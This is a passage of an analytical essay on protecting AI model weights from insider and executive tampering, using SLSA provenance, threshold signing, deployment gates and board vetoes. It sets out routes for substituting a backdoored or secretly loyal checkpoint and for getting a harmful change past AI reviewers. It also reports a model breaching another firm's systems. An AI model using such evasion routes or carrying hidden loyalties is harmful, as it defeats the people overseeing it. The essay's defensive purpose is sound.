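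The attackers here built from branches that should never have produced a release, whereas in the TanStack attack every value in the provenance was as expected. A verifier that checked only the signature and the repository would have accepted the packages, but one that required `main` would have rejected them if the provenance recorded the branch accurately.

Red Hat removed the packages, revoked the compromised credentials and corrected its push protection. It found no malicious versions in any of its products and closed the incident on 17 June. A lab can guard against the same attack by issuing release credentials only to jobs that start from a reviewed branch. If jobs from any branch can get those credentials, a researcher can avoid Source level 4 by creating a new branch.

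### AI systems as authors and reviewers

SLSA currently defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI system can't be one. It can still write code that humans approve. If an AI agent uploads a change under its own account, two trusted humans must review it, unless the organisation has made the agent a trusted robot.

If an engineer asks an AI system for code and uploads the result, the engineer counts as the first trusted person and needs only one colleague's approval. The rule doesn't require the uploader to have written or even read the change. People who write code themselves usually know what it is supposed to do, but the reviewer may be the only person who has looked at AI-written code. If that reviewer is careless, nobody may have checked it properly. A lab could address this by requiring two human reviewers for every change that an AI system wrote, though it would have to rely on engineers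 to declare such changes.

The definition of a trusted robot fits a general coding agent poorly. Dependabot does one narrow job, whereas a coding agent may edit any file it can reach. Because the agent follows instructions, a single engineer can influence it through its prompt, which the definition seems to rule out. SLSA's example of a control on robots' contributions is to require that the robot have provenance at Build level 3 from source at Source level 4. If that standard covers the agent's weights as well as its code, the lab needs the same assurance for its coding model that it is trying to establish for its releases.

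Under Source level 4, two people would have to approve any change that Tang and colleagues' agents made to a running job through a protected branch. Exempting the agents as trusted robots would let them change what a model learns to do without prior human review.

AI systems can be useful as additional reviewers. From Source level 3, organisations may define their own controls and list them in the summary attestation under names that begin with `ORG_SOURCE_`. A lab could require an AI review of every change in addition to two human approvals, and a verifier could then check that the AI review took place.

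An AI review shouldn't replace a human one, because its failures may not be independent. If the same model writes and reviews a change, it may overlook the same mistake twice, and a backdoor in the model would affect both steps. Ten copies of one model could provide little more assurance than a single reviewer. An insider could also test a harmful change privately against the reviewing model and revise it until it is approved before submitting it.

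Two-person review is also less effective when there are too many changes to read carefully. Suppose AI agents propose 400 changes a day and a lab has 20 reviewers who can each spend three hours a day on them. If each change needs two human approvals, reviewers have an average of four and a half minutes per review. The lab would meet the formal requirement, but reviewers would probably approve many changes without understanding them. It would do better to prevent agents from changing reward definitions, release settings and system prompts, or to limit how many changes they can propose to those files, so that two people have time to read each change.

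## What SLSA asks of build-platform administrators

Even if two people review every line of a training configuration, an engineer with administrator rights on the cluster can change the weights without touching the configuration. In SLSA's threat model, administrators have four powers, any one of which can be enough to make false provenance pass all the verifier's checks. In the table, C is again the approved checkpoint (7c1e…) and C′ is the substitute (d48b…).

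| Power | How an administrator could use it | Why the checks pass |
|---|---|---|
| Run any code on the platform | Change the control plane so that it trains from a private configuration but records the official one | The platform's real key signs the expected parameters |
| Read and alter network traffic | Replace 7c1e… with d48b… while the official job reports its output | The control plane signs the digest it received |
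| Use the signing key | Write a record for C′ that names the official configuration, without running a build | The signature is valid and every field looks right |
| Log in to build environments | Edit the weights before the job computes their digest | The record describes the official job and matches the altered file |

If the platform encrypts and authenticates its internal traffic, somebody who controls only the network can't change messages unnoticed. Guarding against the other three powers requires controls on people. If a lab also requires a signed evaluation, all four attacks become harder because the administrator must get C′ through the evaluation or forge its result, though a model with a well-hidden backdoor might still pass.

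### Questions without a pass mark

Since no Build level includes a test of the controls on administrators, SLSA lists questions for consumers to ask the platform's operator. The questions cover how many employees have privileged access, what limits apply to them, how the operator protects their accounts, where it stores its keys and how often it replaces them, and whether it has tested its plan for a stolen key. The operator should also say whether the control plane ever completes a build without issuing provenance.

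SLSA doesn't say which answers are good enough. A platform's operator could answer every question whether 200 engineers can each use the signing key alone or four engineers can use it only in pairs. A verifier that accepts the platform only at level 2 instead of level 3 relies on its administrators just as much, because the platform signs the provenance at both levels. A consumer who doubts the administrators has to reject the platform or accept the risk.

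In SLSA's example of self-assessment by a small software team, the operator follows secure design practices, commissions or runs a penetration test every year, and certifies its own platform. A penetration test mostly shows how an outsider could break in, and it may reveal little about what an administrator could do with existing access.

SLSA version 0.1 limited overrides to a few administrators and required a second administrator's approval. At its highest level, it also required physical and remote access to every trusted system in the supply chain to be "rare, logged, and gated behind multi-party approval". The draft didn't define "rare", but an auditor could at least have failed a platform on which one administrator could act alone.

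A possible Platform Operations track would restore some of this. SLSA's *Future directions* suggests controls for approving, logging and auditing all access to infrastructure, keys and privileged debugging interfaces. These controls would cover the on-call engineers in SLSA's example who can log in to running builds. The outline doesn't repeat the rule about a second administrator for overrides, but the rule could return when someone writes the requirements. Version 1.0 listed the track as a possibility, and the working draft still does.

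SLSA's *Build Environment track*, a working draft, would address part of the problem with hardware. At level 2, the host machine measures the software that a build environment starts from, so that the platform can compare the measurements with known good values. Level 2 also addresses logins with stolen administrator credentials, if the system image contains no active remote-maintenance programs. Level 3 uses processors that encrypt memory to keep out administrators of the underlying machines.

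The control plane remains trusted at both levels, so its administrators could still sign false records. The draft also doesn't yet cover builds that run directly on physical machines, and its section on distributed builds is empty, though a large training run may be both kinds of build.

### Google's check on its own engineers

Google has enforced similar controls internally for years. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the check from which SLSA grew. The check is built into Borg, the system that starts and manages programs on Google's servers. It is meant to stop any employee acting alone from reaching or affecting user data without authorisation, whether that employee is malicious, has lost control of an account or received access by mistake.

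Each service has a policy that specifies which code and configuration may run under the service's identity. By default, Google must be able to trace a program to readable source code from a specified place in the repository. Configuration has to go through the same review and submission process as code. The service's owners write the policy, but any change to it also needs review, so one owner can't relax the rules alone.

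When somebody tries to start a program on Borg, Borg's controller checks the policy before issuing the credentials the program needs to prove its identity to other services. If the check fails, Borg doesn't start the program, even if the person has permission to deploy it. Google described this in 2019 as a change from trusting an identity, and everyone able to use it, to trusting a specific piece of reviewed code. A lab could apply the same idea by granting deployment permission to an approved checkpoint instead of a release engineer.

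At least once a day, a separate process checks whether programs that may still be running comply with the current policies. It alerts the service's owners to programs that no longer comply, including those that started through the emergency procedure.

That procedure exists because engineers may need to run unreviewed code during an outage. A developer sets an emergency flag and gives a justification. The system logs the job's details with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google doesn't mention any approval before the override takes effect. The log and notifications can deter abuse and help colleagues respond quickly, but they don't prevent the first unauthorised program from running.

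Exceptions are a less visible way around the check. Services without sensitive data can have looser policies or switch the check off, and in rare cases other services can do so with an approved exception. Google doesn't say who approves these exceptions or how many there are.

Google has stricter rules for its most security-critical services. Google's June 2024 description defines access as unilateral if someone can perform it "without any approval from another authorized individual". Nobody has unilateral access to these services, even in an emergency, with one exception described below.

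An engineer who needs special rights asks for temporary membership of a role. If another authorised person approves, the membership typically lasts less than a day. For most work, engineers use an intermediary program that accepts only certain commands. It can run harmless commands immediately, such as listing resource use, and require a second person's approval for risky ones, such as deleting files. For the most critical services, a security team audits every grant of access afterwards.

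The exception is when the normal controls have locked everyone out. Google keeps special login keys for such cases offline in tamper-resistant hardware and logs a complete transcript of every session that uses them. Someone can therefore still act alone, but doing so is inconvenient and hard to hide.

All this comes from Google's own descriptions, which don't include figures on how often developers use the override. They show that a large company considers such controls practical, but not that the full system works for research, because Google exempts some machine-learning code.

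### Who administers a lab's platform

A lab that wants to copy this design first has to find its administrators. They may work on at least four systems:

| System | Who might administer it | What one person could do without controls |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Infrastructure engineers | Alter the weights during an official run |
| Checkpoint storage | Storage engineers | Replace a saved state before a job restarts from it |
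| Signing service | Security engineers | Sign a false record for C′ |
| Deployment gate | Release engineers | Switch off the check or add another trusted key |

The deployment gate, which verifies a checkpoint before the lab publishes or serves it, needs as much protection as the signing key. Somebody who can change the gate can get a bad checkpoint past it without forging anything.

For checkpoint storage, the lab can rely on digests and signatures if jobs check them before loading a file. For the other three systems, it needs controls on the administrators themselves. Assigning each system to a different team limits how much one person can reach, but a single cluster administrator could still alter the official run, and a single gate administrator could still let C′ through. Each system therefore needs its own rule that a second person must approve risky actions.

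Separate teams help most when the gate requires evidence from more than one of them. If evaluators sign their results with a key that the provenance team can't use, an administrator who forges provenance for C′ still lacks a signed evaluation for d48b…. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) similarly recommends that users of Google's commercial version of the check keep the deployment policy, the list of recognised signers and the signed statements in separate projects.

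Temporary access would suit a training cluster. Even if every interruption to Llama 3's training had required a special login, engineers would have made fewer than nine requests a day. Most repairs could probably use predefined commands, such as restarting a job on clean machines from its last verified state. The platform could also list every administrator session that touched an official run, and the verifier would hold the resulting checkpoint until someone had read the session's transcript. This check only works if the administrator can't edit the list.

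AI agents may need the same limits as administrators. An agent that can repair machines and restart jobs might have an administrator's powers, and anyone who can change its instructions could use those powers.

A lab should be more careful than Google with emergency overrides. If it publishes weights, people can copy them within minutes, so a notice to the security team comes too late. No emergency justifies publishing an unapproved checkpoint, so the gate for public weights needs no override. A hosted model, however, can need a quick change during an outage. The lab could pre-approve rollbacks to any earlier release it still considers safe, which would deal with many emergencies without an override.

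Daily checks would also be too slow for some attacks. The faulty Grok update of July 2025 was live for 16 hours, so a daily check could have missed it. A serving system can instead check the weights' digest each time it loads them, and compare the prompt with the approved version more than once a day.

### Signing keys that nobody can use alone

The usual way to protect a signing key is to keep it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without revealing the key. SLSA lists these devices as an example of good protection. They make a key much harder to steal, but an administrator who controls the control plane can still send the device a false record and get a valid signature. A lab might notice this by comparing the number of signatures with the number of builds, but the numbers don't change if the administrator alters the record of a real build.

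Threshold signing prevents any one person from signing alone. It splits a private key among n holders so that any k of them can sign together but fewer cannot. The result can be an ordinary signature that the verifier checks with one public key. Threshold signing is stronger than an approval rule in the signing software, because an administrator of that software could switch the rule off.

In a 3-of-5 scheme, let the private key be the number x. The setup chooses random numbers a and b and defines

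f(t) = x + at + bt²,

with all arithmetic modulo a very large prime number. The five holders receive f(1) to f(5). Any three of these values determine the whole curve, including f(0) = x, whereas two are compatible with every possible x. Holders 1, 2 and 3 could recover the key with the formula

x = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3).

For a toy example without the modulus, take x = 6, a = 2 and b = 1. The first three shares are 9, 14 and 21, and 27 − 42 + 21 = 6.

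The holders should never do this calculation, because the machine that did it would then have the complete key. They can sign without assembling the key. A Schnorr signature, a common type, contains the number s = r + cx, where x is the key, r is a random number used only once, and c depends on the message. Holder 1 contributes r₁ + 3c·f(1), holder 2 contributes r₂ − 3c·f(2), and holder 3 contributes r₃ + c·f(3). These add up to s, with r = r₁ + r₂ + r₃. Real protocols include steps to stop a dishonest holder from manipulating the random numbers. They can also let the holders create their shares jointly, so that no setup machine has the key.

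Suppose each of five administrators has a 5% chance of being willing to sign a false record, independently of the others. If each can use the key alone, there is a 23% chance that at least one would do so. With 3-of-5 signing, the chance that enough would cooperate is about 0.12%. Requiring all five would reduce that chance further, but a single lost share would block every signature. With 3-of-5, the lab can still sign if two holders are unavailable.

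The scheme protects only the act of signing. Suppose the gate accepts a release only with a 3-of-5 signature:

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| A holder steals one other share | **Stopped:** two shares can't produce a signature |
| Three holders agree to release C′ | **Not stopped:** their signature is valid |
| Somebody tampers with the holders' screens, so that they see 7c1e… but sign d48b… | **Not stopped:** the holders have approved C′ without knowing it |
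| A cluster administrator plants a backdoor before the evaluation | **Not stopped:** if the model passes, the holders sign the digest of the altered model |
| A gate administrator adds a different trusted key | **Not stopped:** the gate no longer needs the holders |

To counter the tampered screens, the lab can have each holder compare the digest with the signed evaluation on a device that the platform's administrators don't control. To protect the gate, it can require the same 3-of-5 approval for any change to the list of trusted keys, but this only works if no administrator can bypass the rule. Like the reviewers, the holders should come from different teams, although they may still take orders from the same executive.

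People can't approve every provenance record this way, because a run with as many interruptions as Llama 3's would need 467 records. A sensible division would let the control plane sign routine provenance with a key in a hardware security module and reserve 3-of-5 signing for releases and changes to the gate.

### What labs promise about insiders

Labs' published security policies have focused on weight theft. A thief has to read the weights and get them out of the building or network, so a lab can make theft harder by limiting how much data leaves its systems. That limit doesn't stop an administrator from editing a checkpoint where it is stored. To prevent tampering, a lab has to control who can write to the weights or influence the jobs that produce them.

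RAND, a US research organisation, published a scale of five security levels for model weights in 2024, each defined by the attackers that a lab should be able to stop. Security level 3 (SL3) covers criminal groups and insiders, SL4 covers standard operations by leading state hacking organisations, and SL5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable ones. The scale concerns theft, so even a lab at SL4 would need separate evidence that an administrator couldn't alter a model. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels to recommend protection against the theft of weights.

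*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that OpenAI's 2025 framework did not make clear which attackers the company planned to withstand, and that it should name them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached Hugging Face's systems.

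Anthropic has been more explicit about insiders. In October 2024, it described plans to require provenance for software packages and gave SLSA as an example of a suitable framework. It also planned to end permanent, highly privileged access and to require several people to authorise access to model weights. These plans were not binding, and Anthropic said the access controls were meant to prevent weight theft.

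In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the scope of its ASL-3 Security Standard, the protections it requires for models above certain danger thresholds. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded all "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Many platform administrators would fit that description. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the standard as aiming to protect against attempts at "stealing model weights", so the standard didn't promise protection against tampering either.

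Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and deals with tampering directly. It commits the company to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but that commitment alone doesn't extend them to administrators. For AI systems that could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic also plans to collect logs of all critical development work. AI would search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, and for training data or processes that conflict with the company's published principles for its models. This monitoring could expose an administrator who tampers with a run, but perhaps only afterwards.

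The same document recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. At that level of capability, a developer should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer's argument has to account for unauthorised changes to models, and the controls should restrict everyone up to the chief executive. The document also recommends security roughly equivalent to SL4. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these recommendations unconditionally on its own.

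## When the adversary is a lab executive

Anthropic recommends controls that restrict everyone up to the chief executive, which goes further than SLSA, where the producer is trusted. The first threat in SLSA's catalogue is a producer that intentionally harms its own users. According to the entry, SLSA's controls cannot directly mitigate this attack, so consumers must find some other basis for trusting the organisation. An open-source project may have enough active users to notice bad code, or an organisation may have too much to lose in court or in reputation. Whether to trust a producer is, according to the entry, "a judgement call with no straightforward answer".

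Inspection by users and the producer's legal and reputational incentives are both weak grounds for trusting AI models. People who download a model can't read its weights the way they could read open-source code, and they would also need the training data and code to see how the lab made it. The legal and reputational incentives apply mainly to the organisation. A lab that released a tampered model might lose customers and face lawsuits, but the executive who ordered the tampering could expect to gain more personally than their share of that loss, or expect not to be caught.

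SLSA gives a real and a hypothetical example of a malicious producer. The real example is SpySheriff, a program that claimed to remove spyware but was itself malicious. The hypothetical example is a producer with a good reputation that suddenly decides to harm its users. An executive's attack would look more like the hypothetical case, because the lab's earlier releases would have been honest and customers would have good reasons to accept the next one.

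### Insider or producer

SLSA defines a source threat as a change that does not reflect the producer's intent, including cases where "an authorized individual introduces an unauthorized change". The organisation that owns the repository determines that intent. This definition works well when the insider is a researcher, whose private plans are clearly not the lab's. But a chief executive speaks for the lab on most matters. If the executive orders a dataset that makes the model favour them, this could be described as either an insider's unauthorised change or the producer's new intent, and SLSA tries to reduce the risk only in the first case.

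Whether a lab executive has exceeded their authority depends on what they were allowed to decide, which the lab can settle in writing. Suppose the board has reserved release approval for a committee and published the principles that the lab's models should follow. An executive who secretly departs from those principles is exceeding their authority, and the training records can help prove it. But if the chief executive may approve any release and change the principles at will, the same records show only that the lab did what its chief executive wanted.

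The TanStack developers could disown the malicious packages published under their name as soon as they learned of them. SLSA's analysis of that attack says the evidence was accurate "but the build was not what the producer intended". When an executive orders such a build, someone else needs the authority to say that the lab did not intend it.

### Four routes to releasing C′

Suppose C is still the approved checkpoint (7c1e…) and the substitute C′ (d48b…) has a hidden tendency to favour the executive. The lab has adopted the controls described so far, so a release needs reviewed source, signed provenance, a signed evaluation and the approval of three of five key holders. The executive has no signing key or administrator rights, but has authority over the people who have them.

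| Route | Is the provenance true? | Who must cooperate | What evidence remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved change:** the official pipeline produces C′ after a harmful change passes review | Yes, in every field | The author and reviewers, knowingly or not | The change, the approvals and the digests of the inputs |
| **Altered expectations:** the verifier starts to accept the private configuration behind C′ | Yes, and it names the private configuration | The people who approve changes to the expectations | The old and new expectations, and who approved the difference |
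| **Order to administrators:** they sign a false record or waive a requirement | False if they forge the record, true if they only grant a waiver | An administrator of the signing service or the deployment gate, and the key holders unless the waiver covers them | Conflicts with other logs, or a record of the waiver |
| **No check:** C′ goes into use through a channel that has no gate | C's provenance is true, but C is not the model in use | The people who run that channel | Logs of what the servers loaded, and no approval for d48b… |

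In the first three routes, C′ must also pass the evaluation, unless the executive gets that requirement waived too.

An approved change is the hardest route to detect from provenance. The official job reads the official branch, the platform records this accurately, and the key holders honestly approve a model that has passed its tests. Only the author needs to know what the change is for, and an executive with access to the repository could be that author. The reviewers might miss the change's purpose or give in to pressure from a common superior, which can make a second approval much less valuable, as calculated earlier.

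This route also leaves the most detailed evidence, since the source control system records who made each change. An order given in conversation doesn't appear there, so the records may identify the subordinates but not the executive. SLSA describes an optional control for large organisations that preserves the discussion of each change and prevents anyone from editing that discussion once the change is accepted. If a reviewer writes "I object, but the chief executive wants this today", the lab has evidence of who gave the order. SLSA also allows pseudonymous accounts, so a lab that wants to investigate its own staff should be able to link each account to a person.

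Somebody could still delete the source revision after the build, a threat that SLSA's catalogue lists but doesn't address. If the lab has also lost the dataset, an investigator could use the digest in the provenance to confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but couldn't recover the data from the digest alone. The lab should keep the code and data behind each release for at least as long as anyone uses the model, in storage that no executive can have erased without somebody else's consent.

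A change to the expectations can look like a routine update. A lab may add an accepted repository because a team has moved its code, and the reviewers may know nothing about the model somebody plans to build from it. In SLSA's example, a producer can edit the file that lists its own package's expectations, and an attacker adds a malicious repository to the list. Two-party review of such edits helps only if the approvers see which existing checkpoints would pass as a result of the edit, since that would alert them to C′ before its release.

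Ordering an administrator to forge a record is riskier for the executive than requesting a waiver. The administrator who signs the forged record knows that the build it describes never took place, so they could become a witness and can hardly claim to have misunderstood. A waiver is easier to excuse because the executive can cite a commercial deadline and the administrators may sincerely believe that the missing check is a formality. SLSA recommends removing exceptions to source review altogether, and a deployment gate for new weights could likewise allow no exceptions.

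The last route leaves the provenance system untouched. SLSA notes that provenance is only a claim that a build produced an artifact, not that anyone published it. A lab could have flawless provenance for C while running C′ on its servers, and customers of a hosted model would have no file to check.

Use inside the lab is even less visible. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes internally deployed agents as the real frontier of AI capabilities. If the lab applies its gate only to public releases, an executive can put C′ to work on the lab's own research without going through the gate. The missing approval will attract attention only if someone regularly compares the models that are running with those the lab has approved.

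An executive could take any of these routes with provenance that is entirely true, so better protection against forgery would stop only an executive who needs a forged record. The controls can still help by requiring particular people to approve a decision under their own names and by leaving records that others can use against the executive.

### Deterrence when the adversary controls dismissals

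SLSA Build level 2 deters attacks partly through employees' fear of losing their jobs. This assumes that whoever can fire them wants to prevent the attack. If an executive orders the attack, an employee may lose their job for refusing to carry it out.

A simple model shows how this changes the incentives. Let p be the probability that somebody outside the executive's control discovers the act, L what the subordinate would then lose, and R the expected cost of refusing. A subordinate who considers only their own interests will comply if

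pL < R.

Suppose discovery would cost an administrator the equivalent of ten years' salary. Refusing carries a 50% risk of losing their job, which would cost them two years' salary, so R is one year's salary. If p is 5%, complying has an expected cost of half a year's salary, and if p is 20%, two years' salary. An administrator who minimizes expected cost would therefore comply when p is below 10% and refuse when it is above.

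Most people also care about right and wrong, and many would refuse whatever the consequences. The model is still useful for deciding what to protect. An executive can raise R through promotions, dismissals and bonuses, and can lower p by choosing who investigates. Records the executive can't erase raise p, and rules that stop the executive from dismissing certain people lower R. A stronger signature scheme doesn't change either value if the people who hold the keys are willing to obey.

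The executive also faces punishment, but from fewer people. The board can dismiss a chief executive and prosecutors can bring charges, but both need evidence. If the hidden loyalty is part of an attempt to gain lasting control over the company or a government, they also need to act before it succeeds, because afterward they could be unable to punish the executive. An employee who steals from a company can rarely hope to escape punishment this way.

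### The argument that lab leaders are a threat

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seized power in the past needed many others to help them. Soldiers and officials could refuse, which restrained would-be rulers. AI systems that can do the same work could remove this restraint. The paper considers leaders of AI labs as well as political and military leaders, and it treats hidden loyalties as one of the main dangers.

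Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one that somebody has intentionally given a model so that it advances the interests of a particular actor, called its principal, without this being disclosed. An executive's C′ would meet this definition even if every field in its provenance were accurate, because the provenance identifies the inputs but not their purpose.

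*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* names company leaders and state actors as the greatest concerns. Senior executives and technical leads can reach the training infrastructure and use versions of the lab's models that don't refuse requests. They can also bypass security and monitoring requirements, and the essay predicts that their jobs will be among the last that AI takes over. It argues that planting a loyalty would probably be too difficult for one researcher working without AI, so an attacker would probably direct an automated researcher to do it.

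AI agents already do a large share of the work at leading labs. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Agents wrote more than 90% of the code added to its codebase and led 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI's research organisation, agents worked 5.7 days for every day worked by a person.

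People directly inspect very little of what AI agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues are mainly worried about agents that pursue their own goals, but the low rate of human review also matters when an executive gives agents harmful instructions, because few colleagues may see what the agents did.

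The more people know about a plot, the less likely it is to stay secret. If n people know and each independently reports it with probability q, the chance that nobody does is (1 − q)ⁿ.

| People who know | Chance of secrecy if each has a 10% chance of reporting | Chance of secrecy if each has a 2% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 96% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36% |

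If AI agents let an executive replace a team of 20 with two trusted colleagues, the chance of secrecy rises from 12% to 81%. It rises to 96% if the executive also picks two people who are especially unlikely to talk. Requiring approval from people the executive did not choose can counter both effects, but those people count towards n only if they understand what they are approving. Three key holders who see a passing evaluation and a valid record may approve C′ without learning anything they could report.

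The figures on automation suggest that a lab shouldn't assume a large project always involves many human witnesses. They don't show that an executive could already carry out such a plan alone, because agents may refuse harmful instructions or need experts to correct their mistakes.

### Replies to the argument

An executive must tell the agents what to do, which gives defenders an advantage. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that these instructions must be in something close to ordinary language and specific enough to direct the work. A lab could therefore log and review what people ask its agents to do, which may be easier than understanding everything that very capable agents produce. But executives can bypass monitoring, according to the same essay, so this defence works only if the executive can neither switch off the log nor decide who reads it.

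The essay also notes that there are few plausible principals. It estimates about 25 high-priority ones, including lab leaders and senior officials, and between 500 and 2,000 lower-priority ones if technical insiders are included. Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each. The evidence so far favours checking the training data as well. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits of outputs mostly missed a loyalty planted in small models, while checks of the training data caught it. For an approved change, auditors could use provenance to identify which dataset to examine, provided the lab has kept it.

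Legal and reputational penalties also remain. According to the essay, a researcher caught planting a loyalty could be fired, prosecuted or excluded from every leading lab, and would then find it much harder to try again, while foreign governments are harder to remove and punish. Chief executives are also a difficult case, because somebody with enough power has to accept the evidence and act on it. This fits the essay's general point that deterrence needs both credible detection and a credible response.

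*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper by Kwon and colleagues, is more sceptical about governance. It accepts that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with loyalties that a company openly writes into a model's instructions, but argues that secret loyalties are designed to avoid such scrutiny and so need technical solutions. The Grok prompt incidents fit this distinction. Users could find the unauthorised instruction about Musk and Trump because xAI had left the prompt visible, but reading the prompt would not have revealed a preference in the weights.

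Technical and institutional protections depend on each other. Tests and training records may reveal a hidden loyalty, but a board or court has to respond, and a board can't do that if it never receives reliable records. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes to detect insider threats. If the staff who run such a programme report only to the chief executive, they may catch a disloyal researcher but have nowhere to take evidence against the chief executive.

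The case for worrying about executives rests mainly on their access, their possible motives and experiments showing that people can train such loyalties into models. Kwon and colleagues also mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behaviour would concern users whatever caused it, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone secretly planned it. The case for worrying less relies mostly on arguments about how many people would know and what they would do. We lack good measurements of how many accomplices would be needed and how willing they would be to report the plan, so a lab can't safely count on either to stop an executive.

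### What a veto needs

A lab can give somebody the right to stop a release over the chief executive's objection. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people, including chief executives, chief scientists, responsible scaling officers and members of safety and security committees, still make the important decisions about whether to proceed at AI labs. An officer whom the chief executive can dismiss is in much the same position as the reviewers and administrators discussed above, even if company policy calls the officer's decision final.

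Protected tenure would reduce the pressure. A lab could appoint a security officer for a fixed term and let only a committee of independent directors dismiss the officer or change their pay. If the officer leaves, the lab could also suspend new releases until a successor has examined the latest one, so that an executive can't time a release for when the post is vacant. In the earlier model, these rules lower R, which is what the officer stands to lose by refusing.

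The officer also needs information that doesn't pass through the executive. If the executive's staff write every report, they can show the officer C's evaluation while the lab prepares C′. Direct access to the provenance and evaluation records would help, as would the right to question engineers in private.

The veto must also apply to particular weights. If the committee's minutes record only that it approved "the October model", somebody could release a different checkpoint, C′, under that name and claim that the committee had agreed. A signed approval of the digest 7c1e… would identify the exact weights approved, and the deployment gate could block any checkpoint without one. The committee should keep the signing key, because otherwise an assistant in the executive's office could sign on its behalf.

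Such an officer would have considerable power, but only to block releases. A mistaken or spiteful veto could delay a useful model, or a new version that fixes a dangerous fault. The lab can limit this harm by letting the full board overrule the officer if it records its reasons. This weakens the veto, since the executive may persuade the board, but it also means more people have to take responsibility for the release.

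### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's public benefit corporation, can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. OpenAI agreed to these terms when it restructured in October 2025, in a memorandum published by the California Attorney General (2025).

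Several terms protect the committee from the company's management. Its chair serves on the nonprofit's board and can't be a director of the company. The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the board's regular information and anything else the board gets about safety and security. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. In deciding these matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

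The nonprofit must also give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, so an executive would find it hard to have the board quietly abolish the veto. The memorandum can end only with the written consent of both parties, and a court in San Francisco can resolve disputes about it.

When these rules took effect, the committee was less independent than they might suggest. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had left the committee in 2024, but that its three members besides the chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on OpenAI's board. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the boards of the nonprofit and the company were identical except for Kolter. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, welcomed the committee's power to halt deployments. But he thought the overlap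 seriously weakened another safeguard, the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors, because the directors would largely be judging themselves.

Delaware required OpenAI to reduce the overlap. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment that, within a year, at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, would not serve on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. By the Foundation's description, he would count as the second nonprofit director outside the company's board.

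It is harder to tell whether the committee would use its power against a determined chief executive. Fortune quoted Kolter saying that the committee could request delays until the company had taken certain safety measures. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But evidence could also be missing from the public record because the proceedings are confidential, or because management changes its plans before the committee has to intervene. OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't settle the question, since a company can cancel a release without anyone overruling its chief executive.

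In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Altman as chief executive, and the company then reappointed him. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, these events set off the company's restructuring. The dispute did not involve a substituted model, but it suggests that a board may have the legal right to dismiss an executive and still be unable to make the dismissal last. Blocking one release is a smaller step and may provoke less resistance.

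The public terms also leave some of the four routes open. The California Attorney General's memorandum doesn't require the committee to approve a particular digest, so the committee could approve C without being able to confirm that OpenAI deployed it. The committee oversees development and deployment, but its explicit power to halt a "release" may not cover a model that stays inside the company. The requirement to notify California of changes to the committee's authority doesn't expressly cover changes to its membership, so an executive with enough influence over the nonprofit's board might try to replace the members without changing their powers. Delaware requires notice before significant governance changes, and replacing the members might count as one.

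### What employees could report

A committee can't veto a change it doesn't know about, and an administrator may be the first person to notice that C′ has replaced C. Records would let the administrator show the directors that the committee approved 7c1e… while a server loaded d48b…, instead of asking them to take an administrator's word against the chief executive's. The administrator could also give the run number and the names of the accounts involved, all without copying confidential weights or training data. The directors could then demand the two files and compute the digests on a machine that the executive's staff do not control.

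Accurate provenance helps investigators here. In three of the routes, the executive may have avoided forgery, but the true records still contain the harmful dataset's digest, the altered expectations or the waiver. Investigators can use these records to identify who took each formal step, but they would also need messages, testimony and the contents of the dataset to establish why.

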